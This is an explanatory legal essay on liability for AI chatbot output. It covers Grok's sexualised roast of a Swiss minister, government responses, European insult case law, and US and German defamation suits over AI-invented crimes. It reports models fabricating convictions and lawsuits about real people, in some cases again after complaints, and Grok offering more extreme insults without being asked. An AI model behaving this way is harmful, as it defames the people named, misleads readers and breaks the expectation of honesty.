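A law lecture by Thommen (2026), in *Strafrecht BT II*, sorts statements by whether they are facts, value judgements or a mixture, and by who hears them. For a roast of Mayor Orbach that anyone can read, the result looks like this:

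| Line in the roast | Kind of statement | Offence | Can proof of truth excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orbach is a pig" | Value judgement | Insult | No |
| "Orbach took 40,000 euros from a builder", from someone who believes it | Factual charge | Defamation | Yes, and so can good grounds for believing it |
| The same line, from someone who knows it is false | Knowingly false charge | Wilful defamation | No |
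| "Orbach is a thieving pig" | Mixture | Insult and defamation | Only as far as the theft is concerned |

The last line counts as a mixture only if readers take "thieving" literally, which they probably won't if the roast has just complained about parking charges.

Under Swiss law, a speaker accused of defamation has to prove that the accusation they made was true or that there were serious grounds for believing it. Thommen explains this reversal of the usual burden of proof with a custody dispute in which a mother accuses the father of abusing their daughter. If prosecutors had to prove that she knew the accusation was false, and failed, she would be acquitted and he would remain under suspicion. A speaker who accuses someone of a crime in principle has to point to a conviction.

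The defence of truth is less useful to a roaster than to a reporter. Under Article 173 of the *Swiss Criminal Code*, it is not available to people who speak without a public interest or other good reason and mainly to disparage someone, particularly about private or family life. A roast is meant to disparage someone, so a comedian who repeats a true story about the mayor's marriage might never get the chance to prove it.

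Based on the published descriptions, Grok's answer about Keller-Sutter belongs in the first row, so insult is the natural charge. Defamation would depend on whether any line in the full text went beyond name-calling and said something about her conduct.

### Turkey's order and Poland's complaint

Two governments had already objected to Grok's insults in July 2025. In Turkey, its replies to users had insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk, and religious values. An Ankara court blocked particular posts, about fifty by the count of Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor who studies internet censorship. Some news reports said the court had banned Grok, but the chatbot as a whole stayed available. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a separate crime in Turkey, with a maximum sentence of four years.

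In the same week, Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's minister for digital affairs, said that Poland would report Grok to the European Commission over vulgar answers about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Gawkowski argued that freedom of speech belongs to people, not artificial intelligence.

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A complaint to it about an insult therefore concerns the company's precautions, not the individual post. The Commission opened proceedings over Grok in January 2026 in response to a flood of sexualised images. It remains undecided whether a platform also has to guard against rude answers about prime ministers.

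Of the three responses, Turkey's does the most to limit what the public can read, since it hides the text from everyone in the country, including people who wanted to judge for themselves whether it was abuse. Keller-Sutter's complaint did not remove the post, which was already gone when she filed it, but it exposes an individual to punishment.

### Political speech or abuse

In Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok*, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, a Vanderbilt University think tank, argues that free speech covers "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements and that this matters most for speech about politicians. He sees the minister's complaint as part of a trend in which scepticism about AI leads politicians in democracies to call for tighter rules. He groups it with the Turkish and Polish cases,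 and with India's confrontation with Google after Google's model generated a statement that some experts considered Prime Minister Modi's policies fascist.

The Indian example supports Calvet-Bademunt's argument better than the Swiss one. An answer reporting what experts think of a prime minister's policies is clearly political commentary, and a government that objects to it is protecting itself from criticism. Calvet-Bademunt left open whether Swiss law protects the post about Keller-Sutter, saying that would depend on its content.

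Insult laws can also give officials more protection than the people they govern. German law sets a heavier penalty for insulting politicians and makes disparaging the federal president a separate offence. In October 2026 a court fined a man 2,500 euros for disparaging the president in online comments, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mann wegen Verunglimpfung des Bundespräsidenten verurteilt* (2026). After a court fined a Facebook user for calling Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz" (roughly, "Lying Fritz"), the justice ministers of the German states concluded that the heavier penalty for insulting politicians should be abolished, ntv's *Justizminister wollen Paragrafen zu Politikerbeleidigungen eindampfen* (2026) reports. The federal parliament has the final say, and ordinary insult would remain a crime.

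Keller-Sutter's ministry denies that her case has anything to do with political debate and called the post "solely" a "blatant denigration of a woman". Her spokesperson added, correctly, that vulgar insults are a crime in Switzerland, but that doesn't show that they should be.

Simone Eymann of the Public Discourse Foundation, a Swiss group that works against online hate, gave a better reason when she told Swissinfo that victims of online abuse sometimes withdraw from public life, which hurts democracy as well as the victims. In a German study by the Technical University of Munich and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, nearly one in four politically active women who had experienced such abuse had considered giving up their political work.

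The figure measures thoughts of quitting, not resignations, and it covers abuse of every kind, most of it presumably written by people, so it can't show that one vulgar post drives anyone out of office. But it weakens the assumption that punishing insults reduces speech while tolerating them does not, since a councillor who resigns also stops speaking.

Eymann cites Swiss research in which 5% of users wrote 78% of the hate speech. Chatbots may make the problem worse by reducing the effort needed to produce abuse. Someone who would never write a page of sexual abuse may still type one line asking for it out of curiosity or boredom, which is roughly how the user in this case described it.

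Neither Calvet-Bademunt nor Eymann defends sexually abusive insults. They disagree mainly about whether a state can punish them without also punishing mockery. Chief Justice Rehnquist doubted in the Falwell case that any principled standard could separate the two. People can also object to such insults without prosecuting anyone. Blick's *Un site financier sanctionné pour du sexisme envers une élue* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Swiss Press Council, the press's own complaints body, criticised a financial news site for reducing Anna Rosenwasser, a member of parliament, to her body.

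### Where European judges draw the line

European judges have tried to find the standard that Rehnquist doubted existed. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect other people's reputations. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a country's restrictions go too far. Switzerland, Turkey and Poland are parties to the Convention.

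*Eon v. France* (2013) concerned an insult that President Nicolas Sarkozy had used first. In February 2008 a man at an agricultural show refused to shake Sarkozy's hand, and Sarkozy told him "Casse-toi, pauv' con" (politely translated, "Get lost, you sad jerk"). The phrase became famous, and that August Hervé Eon, a left-wing activist, waved a small placard with the phrase on it as Sarkozy's motorcade was about to pass through Laval. French judges convicted him of insulting the president and gave him a suspended fine of 30 euros.

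The European Court ruled for Eon. It accepted that the words were offensive if taken literally, but found that they were political criticism from a political opponent, not a gratuitous personal attack on Sarkozy. It also found that Eon had chosen satire by turning the president's own rudeness on him. The court described satire as artistic expression and social commentary that aims to provoke through exaggeration and distortion. The judges thought that even a tiny criminal penalty could discourage people from using it.

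The court has been even stricter about laws that give heads of state special protection from insult. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), a man had received a suspended prison sentence for Facebook posts, one of them a caricature of President Erdoğan in a dress. The court found a violation of Article 10 and said Turkey should bring its law on insulting the president into line with the Convention. The Ankara court issued its order against Grok's posts less than four years later.

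These rulings don't settle the Keller-Sutter case, because Eon's joke had an obvious political point and a request for crude language about "my favourite chick" has none on its face. The user's lawyer could argue that a roast is a recognised comic form built on exaggeration, and that part of the model's answer concerned her work. Sexual content alone doesn't put a text beyond protection either. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the court ruled four to three that Austria could not ban the exhibition of a painting of a politician and other public figures naked and having sex. The majority thought that nobody would mistake the painting for reality, and that it could be read as the painter's counter-attack on a party whose members had criticised his work.

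So the outcome of the European cases depends largely on whether the insult is a response to something the target did in public life. A vulgar roast about Keller-Sutter's tense phone call with President Trump over tariffs would have a decent claim to protection, while sexual remarks that a user could aim at any woman by changing the name would have a weak one.

German courts draw a similar distinction between criticism of power and personal degradation, and two rulings from 2026 suggest how fine it can be. In April, a higher regional court allowed an X comment that called the politician Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann "Adolfine the warmonger". According to beck-aktuell's *OLG Karlsruhe* (2026), the judges found that the comparison with Hitler attacked her honour but was permissible in the context of the debate on sending arms to Ukraine.

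In October Bavaria's highest court upheld a fine of 2,800 euros for a man who had called a member of the European Parliament a "filthy warmonger", also on X and about Ukraine. In BayObLG's *Grenzen der Meinungsfreiheit gegenüber Politikern bei persönlicher Herabwürdigung* (2026), the judges accepted that politicians must put up with harsh personal attacks on how they use their power, but held that calling a human being filthy is an especially serious degradation that touches the person's dignity.

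Both speakers used the word "warmonger" to attack a position on the war. The one who added a comparison to Hitler did not have to pay, but the one who added "filthy" lost his appeal. The Bavarian judges had a reason, since the Hitler comparison is arguably about policy and "filthy" is not. Still, few people typing a comment could have predicted which insult would be penalized, and a language model asked for a savage roast in German is no better able to predict it.

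### User, developer and platform

The user is the easiest person to hold responsible because they chose the target and asked for vulgarity. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues 'misogynistic' Grok* reports that Monika Simmler, a professor of criminal law at the University of St Gallen, sees a good chance of prosecuting people who write such prompts, even if they later delete the posts. According to World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok*, there is no clear case law on how to divide liability between the user and the platform.

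A user might argue in defence that Grok chose the words. This argument has some weight if the request was mild and the answer vicious, but very little if the user asked for crude and sexual language. That user arranged for the insult, just as someone who hires a ghostwriter to insult the minister does.

Authorship is unusually important in Swiss media law. Under Article 28 of the *Swiss Criminal Code*, prosecutors may generally pursue only the author for an offence committed through publication in a medium. If they can't identify the author or bring that person before a Swiss court, liability passes to the responsible editor or, if there is none, to the person responsible for the publication. Under Article 322bis, whichever of them is liable can face up to three years in prison for deliberately failing to prevent an illegal publication, or a fine for failing through negligence.

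If a court applies these rules to X and treats the user as the author, identifying him could end the case against the company. Swissinfo describes him as a Swiss pensioner, so a Swiss court could presumably try him. If the court decides instead that a text written by a machine has no author, someone at X might be liable for it. Both outcomes are possible only if a chatbot's post on a social network counts as a media publication under the law, and no Swiss court appears to have decided whether it does.

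xAI, the company that makes Grok, has a more general responsibility. Nobody there knew about this request or chose this minister, but xAI's training and written instructions determine how Grok responds to all such requests, so it can prevent thousands of sexualised roasts by changing the model once. Grok's offer to write something more extreme also counts against xAI more than the user, who by the published accounts hadn't asked for a follow-up.

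A platform can usually say that it only hosts what other people write, and Swiss law gives that argument some support. Swissinfo reports that a court cleared Perrin, a former politician, over racist comments that other people had left under his post, because he had not written them and did not know about them. The judges thought a permanent duty to monitor comments would be unreasonable.

X is badly placed to use that argument, since the same corporate group runs both the platform and the chatbot. In *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, Beck and Nussbaum (2026) discuss the sexualised images that Grok produced in large numbers that winter. They see a structural question of responsibility when one company controls how content is made, how it spreads and how the whole system works. Images can be illegal for reasons that don't apply to a rude paragraph, but the point about combined control also applies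 to text, because a company that writes a post and displays it to the public isn't hosting someone else's words.

It is less clear who made the roast public. Swissinfo says the user shared it on X, while The Next Web says only that it appeared on Keller-Sutter's feed. If he copied it from a private chat, he decided to publish it. If Grok posted it as a public reply, the company's system published the insult before anyone could read it.

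Targets can also sue the developer without looking for the user. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked a court to bar Grok from generating sexualised images of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) says her claim relies on data protection law and misuse of private information. Such an order would stop future images no matter who asks for them, which convicting one pensioner would not do. An order against written roasts would be harder to get, because a vulgar opinion about a minister needn't contain private information, and a court would have to describe in advance which jokes the model may not write. Civil suits over false statements differ because a court can at least ask whether the statement was true.

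These differences give a developer reason to treat the same request differently in different products. If a user asks for a filthy roast of Mayor Orbach in a private chat, only the user reads it and decides whether to share it. When the model replies publicly under a post, the mayor may see the insult before anyone has made that decision.

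## When an AI company answers for a false accusation

In most defamation suits over AI output, the accusation is plainly false. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Google hasn't argued that its models' output about the activist Robby Starbuck was true. The companies instead argue that nobody but the plaintiff read the text, that no sensible reader would take it as fact, that nobody at the company was at fault, or that it did no harm.

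*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on law professor Eugene Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that he had counted nine such claims in American courts by June 2026. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025) reported that no American court had awarded damages in one by October 2025, and no award has come to light since in the cases below. A German court, however, has ordered Google to stop making false statements.

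| Case | What the output falsely said, according to the plaintiff | What the user wanted | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement | A summary of the lawsuit | OpenAI won without a trial, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Not reported | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | He committed sexual assault and had a criminal record | Not disclosed | Judge refused to dismiss the case, 24 July 2026 |
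| Keene v. Google (federal court, Illinois) | He is serving a life sentence for murder | Information about him, such as his net worth | Amended complaint, 14 October 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state attorney general sued the company | Information about the company | Return to state court, January 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and v. X | A court found that he committed fraud | Information about his legal record | Volokh reported both suits in June 2026 |
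| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | They run subscription scams | An answer to a search for the company's name and "scam" | Injunction, 28 May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

Starbuck's suit against Meta did not resolve any legal question. techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot* reports that Meta hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot.

The rulings that let Starbuck and Keene continue against Google also have limited significance, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let Walters's case go ahead at the same stage in January 2024, without giving reasons, and he lost sixteen months later.

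### Is one user enough?

The only person who read ChatGPT's claim about Walters was the journalist Frederick Riehl, who checked it and never printed it. OpenAI argued that showing him the text wasn't publication. Walters's lawyers replied, in a brief that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, that under Georgia law communicating a statement to one other person is enough. The judge decided the case on other grounds, so OpenAI's victory doesn't show that a statement made in a private chat is unpublished under defamation law.

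In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), Starbuck has to show that someone besides himself read the outputs. He lists 22, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025, and Google objected that he hadn't said who received any of them. Judge Meghan Adams found his allegations sufficient for now. Starbuck says that his children and colleagues received the false statements, and that two unnamed people approached him about claims they had got from Google's AI. He also says the AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

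Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while calling the others inventions. Adams accepted the user count anyway, because at this stage a claim in Delaware only has to be possible. The figure is nearly worthless as evidence, since a chatbot that makes up convictions can just as easily make up a user count. Google's records would be much better evidence, if they show who received which outputs. Starbuck's lawyer conceded that the two people would eventually have to be named and questioned under oath.

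The problem is likely to recur, because people often find false claims by looking themselves up and can't name anyone else who saw them. Keene has tried to avoid it by listing people who, he says, saw the same or similar results.

### Do warnings stop a reader from taking output as fact?

Riehl was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary, then gave it a link to the complaint. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open documents online, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its money. Riehl was on the foundation's board and knew about the lawsuit. Within an hour and a half, he established that the summary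 was false.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document and that it had a knowledge cutoff date. OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he had seen the program make things up before. He also admitted that he hadn't believed the output.

AEI, a think tank, compares OpenAI's defence with the failure of Jerry Falwell's libel claim over the Campari parody. Both rely on the reasonable-reader test, but the parody was obviously absurd. An accusation that a treasurer embezzled money is plausible, so a reader of the summary had to rely on warnings and background knowledge to recognise it as false. A general warning also accompanies correct answers, so it doesn't help the reader find the wrong one. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins with "Now this may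 not be true, but…".

The law professor Eric Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that lawsuits of this kind are finished if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim. But the ruling can be read more narrowly, because Riehl had been warned about this particular document and knew the real lawsuit. Someone who asks whether a local contractor has a criminal record usually has neither a specific warning nor knowledge of the facts.

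Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that its AI Overviews convey facts, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). The judge, Thomas Durkin, let part of Keene's defamation suit against Google proceed in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he found the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

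Adams likewise refused to rely on Google's warnings in Starbuck's case, because she had no evidence of what they said or who saw them. She added that Delaware law doesn't require a reader to believe the accusation, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief would therefore matter less in Delaware than it did in Georgia.

The Munich court rejected Google's warnings more firmly. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publisher's online shop. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview beginning with "Yes". The search was in effect a loaded question, and the answer was worded as if its premise were true. The Overview described the shop as known for dubious practices and connected it with other companies, although none of the linked pages mentioned such a connection.

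Google argued that informed users know to check the links. Munich Regional Court I (2026) replied that a publisher is still responsible for a statement that readers could disprove by further research. German judges already apply this rule to magazine covers, because many people read only the cover line. The Overview could be understood without the links and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

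That last point is hard to rebut when a company advertises its product as a source of information, but weaker when the product is meant for writing comedy.

Some disputes about meaning involve statements that are only partly wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court ruled against him on registration but not on fraud, and he settled without admitting the allegations. Grok, X's chatbot, answered that he had committed securities fraud "according to" the SEC "and a federal court ruling". The Volokh Conspiracy notes that this seems true of the SEC but false of the court.

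In an earlier case, evidently *Battle v. Microsoft*, the output joined the biographies of two similarly named men with the word "however", attributing one man's conviction for seditious conspiracy to the other. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* says the court sent that case to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling on the point.

### Whose knowledge counts

Fault depends on what somebody knew or should have done, and no court has looked for a culpable state of mind in the software itself. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh argues that the company's knowledge matters, not the AI's. Under Delaware's narrower rule, a public figure who sues an organisation must prove actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication. That is manageable when an editor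 approved an article, but nobody at Google approved a sentence about Starbuck before a user saw it.

Private plaintiffs usually need to prove only negligence, and the Georgia court also considered that standard, asking what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters offered no evidence on that, while OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led its industry in reducing errors. Goldman sees a drawback in this reasoning because a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard and so will usually meet it, while a smaller developer may not.

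Walters also failed to show actual malice. The court classed him as a public figure, at least on gun rights, partly because his radio programme reaches 1.2 million listeners every 15 minutes. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output was false.

Notice from the victim may change that, because someone at the company has then read that the claim is false. By Starbuck's account, he complained publicly in December 2023 about statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawyers sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 outputs in his suit dates from 14 August.

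Google says the problems mostly involved Bard and that it dealt with them in 2023. That doesn't explain outputs from 2025, if Starbuck's dates are right. Google's better argument is that nobody has shown the court what the letters said. If the letters were about one invented crime, they may not prove that Google knew about another. Google also objected that its lawyers weren't the people responsible for the outputs.

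The Delaware Superior Court left both questions for later. Adams thought the letters might have identified the same false claims and reached people who could have stopped them but did nothing. She didn't rule out the legal department as one of the responsible groups, since running such a system takes a team.

Starbuck also relies on an output in which Google's AI supposedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams let this count at the pleading stage because she couldn't rule out that the system understood its own design, but it is weak evidence for a trial. Models often accept what a question assumes, as the experiments with false premises showed, and a jury can learn little about what any engineer did from a confession obtained that way.

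Keene's case may be a better test of notice. He is an author whose work with the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, in which he tries to get a confession from a suspected serial killer. An AI Overview may have confused the two men. Keene alleges that he complained to Google three times in 2025, beginning on 27 May, and that Google privately apologised. He says that an Overview again stated in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence.

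Keene alleges that in the following months, other Overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Those are new claims, and it isn't obvious that a complaint about a murder sentence put Google on notice of them. The repeated claim of a life sentence is much stronger evidence, if he can prove the dates.

Fault mattered far less in the Munich case because the publishers wanted an injunction, which German law grants against whoever directly caused the violation, regardless of knowledge or carelessness. Google argued that, like a search engine, it had to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. The court refused to apply that rule to text that Google's own system had generated.

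Giving notice can be difficult, as the publishers' attempt shows. According to Munich Regional Court I, their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address. They used the online form instead. A similar Overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

### What harm a plaintiff has to show

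Walters admitted in his deposition that the output hadn't damaged him, and he wasn't seeking compensation for any loss. American law often presumes harm when someone falsely accuses another person of a crime, but the court held that his admission defeated the presumption. He couldn't recover punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Starbuck asks for $15 million. He says that he fears for his family, that people have threatened to kill him, and that police have arrested one of them. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, doesn't presume damage. Adams replied that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury, so Starbuck's claim could continue under either state's law. Starbuck will still have to connect his fear to the outputs, which may be difficult because he is an activist who already had enemies.

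Wolf River Electric, a solar installation company in Minnesota, has a kind of evidence that the other American plaintiffs seem to lack. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* quotes a claim from one Google AI Overview that the state's attorney general sued the company in 2022 for deceptive sales practices. Another Overview dated the lawsuit to March 2024. The company says no such lawsuit ever existed.

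Wolf River Electric also says that a customer cited Google's claims in March 2025 before cancelling a $150,000 contract. In a letter to Google, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and it later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. Both totals are the company's own figures, and a court would have to separate customers who left because of the Overviews from those who left for other reasons. The cancelled contract is a much more concrete loss. "Wolf River Electric claims they've got the receipts," Volokh said, as quoted in Futurism. Google responded that it had acted quickly once it learned of the problem.

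So far the large figures have mattered only to a procedural ruling. Google wanted to move the case to federal court and had thirty days to do so after learning that more than $75,000 was at stake. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), that period began with the letter of 14 March 2025, but Google didn't file until 9 June. In January 2026 the federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone. Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than its predecessors because Wolf River can point to lost money and doesn't appear to be a public figure.

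The German publishers didn't have to put a monetary value on any harm to get their injunction. The order forbids Google to repeat eight of the ten claims the first publisher had listed, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. Google had argued that there was nothing left to forbid because its system had already rewritten the text by itself.

### Who provided the words: Section 230

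If a neighbour lied about Mayor Orbach on a social network, Section 230 would generally mean she had to sue the neighbour rather than the network. The protection covers only information that someone else provided, and the statute counts anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. Whether it covers an AI company therefore depends on who provided the chatbot's statement.

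A company can argue that its model only rearranges material from the user's prompt and the writing it was trained on, so other people created the accusation. This is fairly persuasive when the output quotes or closely summarises a web page, but much less so when it contains an accusation of a crime that appears nowhere else. In a typical Section 230 case, such as one in which Verizon, Apple and Snap asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss claims against them, the defendants can point to a person who created the content. Google can't point to anyone who supplied the claim about a nonexistent lawsuit involving Wolf River.

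In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer (2026) hold that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content at all. Henderson and colleagues hold that whether it does depends on the technical details of each system.

Judges have said little about whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for what their models write. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses *Bouck*, an advertising case in which a judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The ruling doesn't bind other courts and wasn't about defamation. Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit. It may do so later, but a company confident of immunity would normally raise it first, because immunity ends a case before the expensive stages of litigation.

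The European Union also limits the liability of services that carry other people's content. The Munich judges held that Google couldn't use those limits, because an Overview has its own wording and structure and, in this case, contained claims found in none of its sources. Earlier German rulings had excused search engines from checking every page, because the job is impossible and nobody could use the internet without search engines. The judges saw Overviews differently, because people can manage without them and Google can at least compare an Overview with the pages it is supposed to summarise.

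The answer may depend on whether the user supplied the accusation. If someone types that Orbach took a builder's money and asks the model to turn that into a limerick, the company has a reasonable claim to Section 230's protection. It has hardly any claim if the user asked for a limerick about potholes and the model added the bribe.

### Volokh's argument and the strict-liability reply

Volokh argued for liability in a 2023 article, "Large Libel Models?", which Private Law Theory's *Defamation by Hallucination* reviews. He starts from ordinary defamation law. A company offers a program that answers questions about real people, and users rely on the answers. When an answer is a false accusation, the company has communicated it to a reader, much as a newspaper does.

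An accusation can still do harm when readers know that its source sometimes makes mistakes. Volokh has also argued that as models become more accurate, people trust them more, so the remaining errors may do more damage.

He proposes two ways to show that the company was at fault. A public figure could notify the company of a specific falsehood and sue if it keeps appearing, since the company would then know about it. A private person could argue that the company carelessly failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as checking whether the quotations in an answer exist.

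The Georgia court gave the strongest reply. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing it would make mistakes. The court answered that this would be strict liability, meaning liability however careful the company had been, and that under such a rule a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all." Newspaper publishers also know they will print some errors, and the law doesn't treat starting a newspaper as negligence.

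This refutes Walters's version of the argument but leaves most of Volokh's intact. A rule doesn't demand perfection if it requires a company to stop repeating a particular falsehood after a warning, or to take precautions that other developers already take.

A notice rule has a different weakness, because people can send notices about true statements. A mayor with a real conviction could write to every AI company and deny it, and a cautious company might block the subject entirely. For ordinary search results, German law requires action only when a notice reveals an obvious violation. A similar rule could work for AI output because an invented crime is relatively easy to check. If neither the company nor the model can find a source, the company has little reason to keep repeating the claim.

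Google told Senator Blackburn that such errors are unavoidable in language models. That may be true of errors in general, but it doesn't explain why the same false claim of a life sentence would reappear a year after Keene's complaint, if it did.

### Whether generated text has free-speech protection

Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) reports that the Munich court also held that statements generated by an AI Overview have no free-speech protection. In the court's view, an AI's statements are the product of an algorithm, unlike a person's opinions, which may be protected. Poland's digital minister said much the same when he complained about Grok.

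American judges haven't drawn that line. The Georgia court judged OpenAI under the actual malice rule, which exists to protect free speech. One can defend this without believing that a machine has opinions, because readers have an interest in receiving information and people at the company decide how the model writes.

The difference would matter most for satire, because German law also gives satirists considerable freedom. If a generated joke is nobody's speech, a company sued over it in Germany might be unable to claim that freedom. A user who requested the joke and posted it could still argue that it was their own expression, made with a tool.

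The Munich ruling may not last. Google said it disagreed and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital. No appeal decision had been reported by early December 2026. A Berlin court ruled on AI search answers within days of the Munich court, and the German law firm SKW Schwarz writes that the two courts took different approaches.

### Has anyone sued over a requested joke?

None of these suits is known to involve a joke. Riehl wanted a summary of a legal document, and the German query was a search about a business. Keene, Wolf River and Grybniak complain about answers that were supposed to inform.

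Starbuck's suit against Google is the uncertain case, because Google says he hasn't disclosed the prompts. Google has also said that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce something misleading. The outputs on his list read like biography and include a restraining order, a nanny's accusation and a 2001 conviction. But a user could have received the same details by asking for an outrageous fictional life story. A court would then have to ask what that user understood. The two people who came to Starbuck with questions apparently did not think they had been reading fiction.

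### A satirical article with an invented conviction

Suppose a user asks for a satirical article about Mayor Orbach's love of fountains. The model writes that she has ordered one for every pothole in town, and falsely mentions in passing that she pleaded guilty to insurance fraud in 2019. The user assumes the guilty plea is real and posts the article in the residents' group. Orbach considers suing both the user and the AI company in an American court.

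Publication is easier to prove here than it was for Starbuck, because the group has named members and some of them have probably commented. The company could say that it communicated the article only to the user, who chose to post it. That may not help much, since in many states the original speaker is also responsible for reasonably foreseeable repetition, and people who ask for a satirical article often want to show it to somebody.

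Meaning depends on which reader the court considers. If that reader is the user in the chat, the company has a better argument than OpenAI had, because the user asked for satire, although this user took the conviction for real background. The residents saw neither the request nor the company's warnings, and a guilty plea for insurance fraud is quite believable. Orbach should easily win this point against the user who posted the article, unless the rest of the article makes clear that everything in it is invented.

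Fault is harder for Orbach to prove, because she is a public official and has to show actual malice. The user believed the guilty plea was real. Failing to check it was careless, but recklessness requires that the speaker actually had serious doubts. Nobody at the company had heard of her supposed fraud. So even though the falsehood was damaging and many people read it, there may be no defendant with the necessary state of mind.

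Her case against the user is stronger if the user knew that the conviction was invented. A court following *Isaacks* would ask whether the user knew that the residents might take it as fact, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Posting it without any sign that it was satire would be good evidence of either.

The result changes again if the article is about Orbach's neighbour, who runs a bakery and holds no office. Negligence would normally be enough, and a jury could well decide that a reasonable person looks up a fraud conviction before announcing it to the town. Against the company, the neighbour would need evidence of what a careful developer does, which Walters never provided. Records showing that the company knew its model often added crimes to comic articles, and had an easy way to prevent it, would help a great deal, because knowing only that models make mistakes was not enough in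 Georgia.

Notice is less useful against satire than against search answers. Orbach could write to the company about the false claim of insurance fraud, and the company could block it, but the next comic article might falsely say she was convicted of arson. A court would then have to decide whether her letter gave the company notice of one false sentence or of a fault in how its model writes satire.

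The neighbour could show harm more easily than Walters could. Only Riehl read the false claim about Walters, and he didn't believe it. If customers stop buying the neighbour's bread and say why, the neighbour has the same sort of evidence as Wolf River.

Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so the user might argue that the company's model provided the conviction and that the user only passed it on. Stronger evidence that the model invented the crime by itself would help the user's argument and weaken the company's claim to immunity. Orbach would reply that the user asked for the article and was therefore partly responsible for creating it. No court appears to have decided such a case.

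In Germany, Orbach might get an injunction without proving anyone's state of mind. She could also invoke data protection law, which the Munich publishers couldn't use because they were companies. But the Munich judges relied on the Overview being presented as an answer, with no sign that it was unreliable. An AI company would argue that a response to a request for satire is different. That defence is reasonable for the fountains, but it is hard to see why it should cover the guilty plea, since neither the user nor the residents had any reason to think the plea was part of the joke.

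## What developers tell their models about jokes on real people

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long behaviour specification, a written account of how their models should act, but neither company has written a general rule about jokes on real people. Readers have to infer their positions on roasts and mock news from rules about abuse, honesty, law and harm. xAI publishes some of the instructions it gives Grok, while the best-known passages of Meta's rules became public only because Reuters obtained them.

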